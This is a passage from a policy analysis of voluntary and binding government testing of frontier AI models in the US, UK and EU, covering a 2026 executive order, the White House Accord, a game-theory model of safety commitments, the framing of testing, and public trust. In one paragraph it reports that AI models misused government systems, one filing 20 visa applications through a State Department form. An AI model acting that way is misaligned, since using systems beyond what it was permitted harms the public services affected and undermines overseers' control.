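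The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so a developer that joins gives up some control over who its first customers are. The order does not define who can be a trusted partner, but the stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or power company that received a model early could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the same tool. Early access would also be commercially valuable, and Ropes & Gray warn that the arrangement could create tiers in which some companies regularly get the best models first.

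Section 3(c) of the June 2026 order prevents anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. An agency therefore could not use the order to demand that a developer obtain permission first. But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, so Congress could still pass a licensing law, a president could issue another order, or an agency could use powers it already has.

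Officials met the leading developers at the White House in early August to settle how the framework would work, but the government kept the resulting rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders still have to rely largely on the order's text.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. The White House had already invited leading AI executives when it postponed the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

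BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the draft and the order Trump signed 12 days later. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access before release to other trusted partners, and the final order reduced this to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The draft also had the departments consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order runs the consultation through the Secretary of Commerce.

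Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because the government still set the standard for which models were covered and still helped choose the early partners.

Companies would have had little reason to fight over the length of the window if they thought they could ignore the scheme without consequences, so the bargaining suggests that they expected to take part. Some may have expected pressure if they refused, but others may have wanted the government's help on terms that suited them. Even a company that is happy to cooperate would prefer a window of two weeks to one of three months.

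### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop defence contractors from using a company's products in their military work. The designation followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

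Anthropic was already letting CAISI test its models, and its dispute with the Pentagon was about something else. The case is therefore poor evidence that the government would punish a developer for refusing a test. It does show how serious the consequences of refusing the government on another subject can be. The Pentagon didn't just decline to buy Anthropic's product, but used a power that also affected the company's business with others.

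Other developers could draw a lesson from this even if no official mentions the case to them. A company deciding whether to join the June 2026 scheme knows that the Department of War helped design it and that the NSA, which belongs to that department, runs the benchmark. Even a small chance of a similar reaction might discourage it from refusing. This pressure is very hard to measure, since a company that gives in to it will usually say it was glad to cooperate.

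### The request to let American testers go first

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partner countries, and that this was already policy for every new frontier model from an American company.

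OpenAI and Anthropic could formally have refused the White House's request, which cited no law and named no penalty. But Politico reported, according to the Greek article *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on enikos.gr, that the request forced them to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. They had reason to take that risk seriously, because the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in the year.

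Anthropic appears to have complied. It told customers that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, so the company may have had other reasons for leaving out UK AISI.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without upsetting the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment.

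I would call the request informal pressure rather than a voluntary arrangement, mainly because companies seem to have waited for the US government's permission before changing their plans.

The evidence for that comes from only one company and one model, and UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Still, the episode showed another weakness in the British scheme, because for a few weeks even a willing developer had to consider whether a foreign government would object.

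### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to a plain promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the single page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it commits each company to four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The companies choose and hire the auditors, so the Accord does not itself give government testers access to anything.

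Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Accord includes no legal sanction. It states only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", which is at most a weak threat of regulation.

On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

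- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

A deadline makes a promise easier to check. Before December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, but by January it will have missed a public deadline. The Accord nevertheless remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company could also meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it very little to examine.

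Breaking the promise may still have consequences beyond embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it might have a case against a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy. The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's second deadline, so the companies have an incentive to show progress before it decides whether to recommend binding rules.

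The same task force has already presented a demand as mandatory without an obvious legal basis. On 9 October Anthropic told officials that its models had misused government systems. One had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The task force responded that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

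Eight days later Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Yet the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The October statement is therefore best understood as strong informal pressure. A company that ignored it would take a serious risk without being able to look up the punishment.

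### Binding duties in Europe and Illinois

A legal duty carries penalties for companies that break it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do.

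Under the Act, developers carry out or arrange the evaluations themselves. The Commission can demand access to a model to investigate it, but developers do not have to submit every model to a government laboratory before release. A binding law can therefore involve less routine government testing than a voluntary scheme.

Another difference, according to Cooley, is that the American benchmark is classified, while the Act's rules for sorting systems by risk are published. A developer in Europe can read the rules and estimate whether they apply, but a developer in the United States has to ask the NSA whether the benchmark applies.

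The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary in a narrower sense, because developers can choose whether to sign it but must meet their duties under the AI Act either way. The code describes how to meet those duties, and signatories can point to it to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and so had to demonstrate compliance another way. A company that doesn't sign loses some convenience and certainty, but it can be fined only if it breaches the duties themselves. We can therefore learn little from the code about whether companies would cooperate without a law behind it.

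Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois has made safety audits mandatory. A developer that has to hire an auditor under state law gives up little by promising the White House that it will hire one, provided the same audit can satisfy both the law and the promise.

Legal force does not guarantee that a rule will last. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to test their models and report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The voluntary memoranda of August 2024 remained in place after the change of president, though CAISI later renegotiated them.

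### A model of voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use a mathematical model of a race between developers to argue that voluntary commitments can work better than rules that apply to everyone (*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*).

Two teams compete over many rounds, on average W of them, and each team works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs c per round and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at a faster speed, s. In each round the teams divide a market benefit, b, in proportion to their speed:

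| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| An unsafe team earns | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The team that finishes first also wins a large prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. An unsafe team runs a risk, p, of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

With the values that Han and colleagues mostly use (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000), the prize matters far more than the market benefit. At a disaster risk of 60 per cent, two safe teams earn an average of 51 each per round. If one switches to unsafe work, it can expect about 61, and its safe rival gets 0.6. If both work unsafely, each can expect about 31. Each team therefore does better by working unsafely whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked safely.

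This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. When the prize is large, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones only if p is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is about 33 per cent here. Teams in the model copy competitors that earn more, and this copying spreads safe work without any help only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 per cent. Between these two values, safe work is better for the teams as a group, but they need some other reason to choose it.

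A regulator could punish all unsafe work by slowing the offender down. If the punishment is effective, however, it also discourages unsafe work when the risk is below 33 per cent, where the teams gain from taking it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high enough, but it often will not know the risk of a new technology in advance.

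Their alternative lets teams choose whether to commit to safe work. A commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. The rival or an outside institution punishes a team that commits and then cheats, but not one that openly declines. In the simulations, teams that openly decline and work unsafely dominate when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams are often those that commit, punish cheats, and work unsafely whenever their rival refuses to commit. Unsafe work is less common than under punishment alone, and at low risk the over-regulation disappears. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

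In this model, a team that declines faces no fine, but it loses the chance to take advantage of a careful rival, because the rival stops being careful too. The commitments also depend on punishment. When punishing a cheat does too much harm to the team that does it, some teams promise safety and then break their word.

The June 2026 order and the White House Accord therefore resemble only half of the proposal. Companies can choose whether to join, but neither document sets a penalty for those that join and then break their commitments. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as a punishment. This might work for a publicly missed deadline, but it would work much less well for a weakness known only to the developer and a classified tester.

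The model also leaves out much that matters for frontier AI. In the model, teams can see when a rival has cheated, which is often difficult in practice. A disaster destroys the earnings of the team responsible but harms nobody else, so the finding that risk-taking is sometimes best for the group does not account for harm to the public. Customers do not reward safe teams either. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a vaccine maker needs approval before people will trust and use its product, but they assume that AI developers can mostly release theirs without it. If testing did win customers, as ministers hope, safe work would be more attractive than the model implies. The paper is a useful argument for making commitments optional and then enforcing them, but it gives much less support to commitments that nobody enforces.

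### Is the order compulsory in practice?

Many of the lawyers who advised companies on the June 2026 order doubted that it would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray summed up their concern as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". If most leading developers join, a company that stays out may look careless to customers and investors. It might also face trouble in court, because judges in negligence cases often ask what a reasonable company would have done, and a claimant could point out that its competitors had let the government test their models.

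Other firms made similar predictions. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says participation may become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could be a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the 30-day window in their release schedules. A company that does so has begun to treat the window as a normal part of releasing a model.

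These are forecasts, and law firms have a commercial reason to tell clients that a new policy needs their attention. Cooley stressed that participation is not mandatory and that the order creates no new civil liability. It also advised developers to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of joining, which would be pointless if they had no choice. A norm is also different from compulsion. If companies join because customers prefer tested models, the pressure to join comes from the market, and the scheme is working as its supporters said it would.

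The objection is more convincing when the pressure comes from the government itself. The supply-chain designation and the US-first request show that the administration is willing to use its influence over AI companies in ways that no testing agreement describes. Section 3(c) offers little protection against this, since officials do not need a licensing power to make a request. Small developers may find it hardest to refuse because they have fewer lawyers and less influence in Washington, though officials may also care less about their models.

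### Can it stop a dangerous release?

Critics who want binding rules argue that the scheme is too weak. If the NSA tests a covered model and concludes that criminals could use it to shut down hospitals, the June 2026 order does not require the developer to fix the problem, extend the 30 days or cancel the release. A developer that expects a bad result can also decline the test. The scheme is weakest against the companies that most need checking, assuming that reckless developers are less likely to volunteer than careful ones.

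Supporters can reply that much of the order concerns defence, and that stopping releases was never its main purpose. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen government systems, help hospitals, banks and local utilities, and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs. If the government and its trusted partners receive a model several weeks before everyone else, they can repair some of the weaknesses it finds, so that its release does less damage.

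This is a good argument for early access to models skilled at hacking, but it has limits. A small hospital may take months to install a software fix that a large bank installs in a day. Early access works poorly for dangers that no software update can remove, such as help with making a biological weapon, and the order does not cover those. It also depends on the developer taking part.

The government could still try to stop a release by other means. It has shown that it can restrict who receives an American company's models, and a direct appeal from the White House might persuade a developer to wait. But developers could not know in advance what finding would lead officials to intervene, and the public could not check whether officials had applied the same standard to every company. A law that allowed officials to block a release could set out the grounds for doing so and give the developer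 a right of appeal, but it would also end the voluntary scheme for the models it covered.

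## Safety, security or innovation: how schemes are presented

Officials can present the same hacking test as safety work, stressing the harm it may prevent; as security work, stressing the threat from spies and criminals; or as support for innovation, stressing the better product that results. This choice of which purpose and which risks to emphasize is called framing.

A government can rename an institute without changing its mandate. The mandate changes only if the staff have to test for different risks, answer to different officials or consult different people. Ministers often announce a new name and a new mandate together, so it helps to compare the official texts on these points.

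| Official text | Risks named | Who is in charge | Partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK founding paper, November 2023 | Misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | DSIT | Companies, universities, civil society, security agencies |
| US founding plans, November 2023 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unlabelled AI content, emerging risks | NIST | Companies, universities, civil society |
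| UK renaming, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | DSIT | Home Office, defence and security agencies |
| US renaming, June 2025 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI | NIST | Companies, defence and security agencies |
| June 2026 order | Hacking | Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Developers, operators of critical infrastructure |
| CAISSI's task list, November 2026 | As in June 2025 | NIST, reportedly with two White House officials | As in June 2025 |

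Testers may have looked for risks that official texts don't mention. The texts show what governments wanted people to think the testing was for.

### What the founders promised

In UK AISI's founding paper of November 2023, DSIT planned to test for psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as risks from weapons and hacking. It promised to build on the work of outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society.

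The paper put both safety and security within UK AISI's scope. It defined "AI safety" as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack or theft. By these definitions, testing whether a model could help make a chemical weapon was safety work. Ministers later used "security" to mean national security and crime, so they could call the same test security work without changing it.

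The U.S. plans were similarly broad. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce put the new institute in charge of the government's work on "AI safety and trust", including standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and named civil society and universities among the partners. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds privacy and algorithmic discrimination (software treating some groups of people unfairly) to the institute's areas of work.

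Both governments were already linking safety to wider adoption of AI. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce quoted Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, as saying that "safety fosters innovation". During Biden's presidency, the department also published a speech saying that safety work could spare the industry heavier regulation. Biden's officials had thus claimed to serve innovation before President Trump's officials added the word to the institute's name.

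### Britain swaps "Safety" for "Security"

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025. DSIT said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. UK AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry).

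In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included biased outputs and discrimination among the likely subjects of early tests. Perhaps UK AISI had done little work on bias by 2025, and the renaming ended only a plan to do more.

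Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. He did not say in the letter whether anyone would check unreleased frontier models for bias. UK AISI was the part of government that had early access to such models.

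Kyle still warned that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, a concern that fits poorly under a heading of crime and national security. AISI still studies human control of AI and AI's influence on people's views, so some of the "societal" agenda of 2023 survived the renaming. The institute's current examples of its research do not include discrimination or privacy.

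AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the technology industry, objected to the defence partnership. It saw the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems have their own security weaknesses. DSIT had described the partnership as a way to assess risks. A defence laboratory can help test a model without the armed forces adopting it, but a testing institute close to the military may find it harder to criticise military uses of AI.

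### The American renaming and the AI Action Plan

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he was turning the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI would stay secure to "our national security standards".

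In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. It was also a strange complaint about an institute that relied on voluntary agreements and had no power to restrict companies.

CAISI stayed within NIST and continued much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models and helping to write voluntary standards. But its new task list focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not include discrimination, privacy or the labelling of AI content. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government and was to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick did not mention universities or civil society.

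He also gave CAISI tasks concerning foreign rivals, including assessing international competition in AI and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. In this mandate, "innovation" meant both letting American companies build things and helping them stay ahead.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) took the same approach that July. It promised to remove "onerous regulation". It also told CAISI to work with developers on evaluating frontier models, because the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). The plan directed CAISI to help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, to help develop standards and equipment for the teams that respond to security incidents involving AI.

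The plan treated bias very differently from how the founders had in 2023. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and CAISI's tasks no longer included checking for unfair treatment of particular groups. But the plan still treated political slant as something to check for. It asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and it wanted federal agencies to buy only language models free from "top-down ideological bias".

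A body described as friendly to innovation may still produce findings that lead to rules. The law firm Steptoe notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations itself, but its evaluations could prompt other agencies to regulate.

NIST also shows that officials can drop the word "safety" and keep some of the subject. In 2026 it renamed its AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The group consists of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations and advises on measurement. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six new working groups deals with bias and limitations of generative tools, and another with risks and impacts. This is modest evidence of continuity, because FedScoop found almost no public record of what the consortium had done in its first two years.

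### The June 2026 order and the word "oversight"

When President Trump signed the June 2026 order, the White House posted on social media: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It added that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, attributes the post to the White House science office, which was responding to a New York Times story. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also rejected the idea that the order could become an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States.

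The post is accurate as worded, since the scheme covers only models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold, and developers can decline to take part. But a government can oversee the most capable models without examining every new one. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), in Scientific American, describes the same order as an attempt to get more oversight of frontier models. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *New AI Executive Order* that the administration presented it as consistent with deregulation. Both descriptions fit the order's text, but they give very different impressions of the scheme when read alone.

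The word "safety" does not appear in the published order. In it, Trump promises to deploy "the best and most secure technology", although the White House fact sheet on the order says "the best and safest tech". The change went well beyond wording, because the order covered only hacking and put the Treasury and the security agencies in the lead instead of NIST. It did not name CAISI, whose broader testing continued alongside the new scheme.

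Presenting the order as a security measure won it some unlikely supporters. CBN quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling it "a step in the right direction". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was rebuilding what it had "hastily dismantled". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it. Londoño objected mainly to the power it gave the NSA's director, which he feared the government could use against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. That power follows fairly directly from calling the scheme a security measure, since security agencies then run it and keep the criteria secret.

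### "Super intelligence" and a new name for CAISI

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's reasoning that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". For now, the order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, officials had 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

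Researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so an official who announces a test of "super intelligence" under the order may only mean a test of a chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) criticises the order for inviting this confusion and for treating public concern about AI as a branding problem.

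The renaming of CAISI to CAISSI is the clearest case of a change in words alone. NIST's task list under the new name repeats the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The named risks are still cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The more important change at the centre was in who runs it. In October The Information reported that, six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. Three of its senior officials were now to move to the White House and report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the report is right, the White House had been gaining influence over the testers since about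 April, well before the centre was renamed.

Official language began to mention consumers again at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports Trump as saying that the force would handle the government's dealings with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law. But we can tell little from the list of groups to be consulted about what anyone will test, and TechRadar lists the task force's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches.

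### Would a different frame win more support?

Politicians have acted as if the name matters to the public. Kyle told Onwurah that having "Security" in UK AISI's name brought it into line with public expectations, but he cited no survey. Trump told reporters that "artificial" was a fake word and "super" a better one.

An ordinary opinion poll cannot show whether they are right. Tom's Hardware cites one in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. This suggests that "safety" is a popular word, but the same people might have rated "security" just as highly.

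A survey experiment could test whether the way a scheme is presented changes support for it. Researchers would describe the same scheme, such as a voluntary government test lasting up to 30 days, to several randomly chosen groups. One group would read that the test prevents accidents and harm to users, another that it protects the country from hackers, and a third that it keeps the country ahead of China. Any difference in support beyond chance would come from the reason given, because the descriptions would otherwise be identical. If about half of people supported testing to begin with, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

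The result might not hold in a real political argument, where opponents offer their own frames. Someone who supported testing described as "protection from hackers" might support it less after hearing opponents call it an "FDA for AI". Experiments on AI regulation in general may not predict support for voluntary testing either, since people could support a binding law but see little point in a test that companies can refuse.

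The welcome for the June 2026 order is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than an experiment would be, because the technology had changed too. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, had called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model's apparent hacking ability. After that, officials might have backed early access under almost any name.

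### What the security frame saved and what it cost

Some supporters of testing think that presenting it as a security measure saved it in the United States. The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day and described his policies as harmful, so it could easily have closed the institute. Instead, it kept the staff testing models for cyber and biological risks, and in 2026 it added new agreements with developers. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

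The timing supports this view. Lutnick kept the institute in June 2025, ten months before Mythos, so alarm over that model cannot explain its survival. But the same statement credits the support of lawmakers, industry groups and the public, and the institute might have survived with that backing even under its old name. The framing probably made it easier for an administration opposed to regulation to accept what others were asking for, but it is harder to show that the institute could not have survived without it.

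Carvao (2025), writing a month after the renaming, saw a real shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The official texts support his view on the loss of civil society partners and of work on privacy and discrimination. For example, a new model might give worse medical advice to people who write in non-standard English. Under the 2023 plans, a government tester might have looked for this flaw before release. It is not among the risks listed in CAISI's tasks, and a model could pass every hacking and weapons test and still have it.

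Presenting testing as a security matter may not have caused this loss in the United States. The administration's instructions to NIST show that it objected to the work on diversity and misinformation itself, and it would probably have dropped that work however testing was presented. In 2025, the realistic alternative to a narrow American institute may have been no institute.

The British case for narrowing is weaker. Kyle's government was not trying to abolish UK AISI, and its party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The renaming came three days after US Vice President JD Vance attacked "onerous" AI regulation at a summit in Paris, so the government may have wanted to please Washington, though Kyle gave other reasons. Britain could probably have added the criminal misuse team and kept testing for bias and discrimination.

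## Trust: whose it is and whether testing raises it

Governments have promised that testing will make people trust AI more, whether they presented the testing as a matter of safety, security or innovation. Testers can report what they find in a model, but people decide for themselves whether to trust it. Many know little about the test but have firm views about the government behind it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

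A model is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it. People trust a model if they are willing to rely on it, and they may trust a bad model or distrust a good one. A hospital that relies on a model for medical advice would be better off trusting it less if the advice is poor. A sensible aim for testing is therefore what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "well-calibrated trust", in which people rely on a system about as much as it deserves.

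Trust also differs from use. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two-thirds used AI with some regularity, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it.

People who use a product without trusting it can still check its answers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot in this sense stops looking up the cases it cites. That saves time, but a lawyer who never checks won't notice if the product gets worse.

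### Who is supposed to trust the model

The main decisions members of the public make about AI are whether to use a chatbot and which politicians to support. They usually learn of a government test, if at all, from a sentence or two in the news.

Business customers have more at stake and more ways to check a model. A bank that wants a model for customer service can run its own trials and write promises into the contract. It cannot easily repeat a government test for help with biological weapons, and a good result on that test is little evidence that the model will quote mortgage rates correctly. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker impersonate a user, would matter much more to the bank. Brundage and colleagues also list investors and insurers among those who need reliable evidence about AI companies. An insurer, for instance, needs it to price the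 risk of a failure.

Government buyers may see results that outsiders cannot, including some from classified tests. Such a test might reassure a defence ministry without affecting anyone else's trust in the model.

Allied governments must decide whether to trust another country's tester. If CAISI told Britain that an American model's protections held, British officials could not easily confirm this unless UK AISI could test the model too. If the White House's request of September 2026 had stood, Britain would have had to rely on American findings for new models, at least for a while.

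### The argument in four premises

The claim that testing gives people good reason to trust a model depends on four premises:

1. The test is informative, meaning that dangerous models fail it more often than safe ones.
2. The tester is honest about the result.
3. The audience learns the result.
4. The audience updates on it, changing its view by about as much as the result justifies.

An example with invented numbers shows how informative a pass could be. Suppose developers build 10,000 models and 10 per cent are dangerous. Of the dangerous models, 60 per cent fail the test, as do 5 per cent of the safe ones.

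| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model in this group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models before the test | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Models that pass an honest test | 400 | 8,550 | 4.5% |
| Models that fail an honest test | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| Models that pass when pressure turns half of all fails into passes | 700 | 8,775 | 7.4% |

A pass more than halves the chance of danger, to 4.5 per cent, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If pressure on the tester turns half of all fails into passes, a pass lowers the chance only to 7.4 per cent, but people who don't know about the pressure will still think it is 4.5 per cent. People who wrongly suspect pressure will give an honest pass too little credit.

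How much people trust a model after it passes also depends on what they believed before the test. Someone who thought half of all models were dangerous should still put the chance that this one is dangerous at about 30 per cent after an honest pass. Someone who started at 10 per cent should reach a lower figure from the same result, and both will have reasoned correctly.

Ministers who expect testing to raise trust in AI generally are relying on something else happening as well, such as developers repairing or withdrawing the models that fail. An honest test makes well-informed people more confident about the 8,950 models that pass and much less confident about the 1,050 that fail. On average these changes cancel out, because 1,000 of the 10,000 models are still dangerous, so testing alone gives people no reason to trust AI more overall. If developers repaired all 600 dangerous models that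 the test caught, the share of dangerous models would fall to 4 per cent. The repairs would make AI safer even if nobody outside heard about them, but people would have no new reason for trust until they did.

The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 therefore matter more to the ministers' case than any number of passed tests. The first premise depends on the limits of testing, which an earlier section described, and the second on the tester's independence, which the next section examines. Polls and experiments are more informative about the other two premises.

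### Do people learn the result?

The third premise looks weak for the general public, because people who have never heard of a tester are unlikely to know what it found. In January 2026, Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australian adults for the Safe AI Campaign, which favours regulation. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 9 per cent had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. Only 4 per cent recalled seeing or hearing anything in the past few months about new government plans or actions on AI. Awareness may be higher in Britain and the United States, whose institutes are older.

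The same gap in awareness exists for AI rules in general. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report of the 47-country survey, found that 83 per cent of people did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country.

Testing may affect trust even among people who don't know who the tester is. Few airline passengers could describe how aircraft are certified, yet many fly with some confidence that somebody has checked the plane. But passengers can also look to decades of safe flights, while voluntary AI testing is only a few years old. Testing is more likely to affect the trust of large customers, because they can pay specialists to read a technical report.

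### Who people want to do the testing

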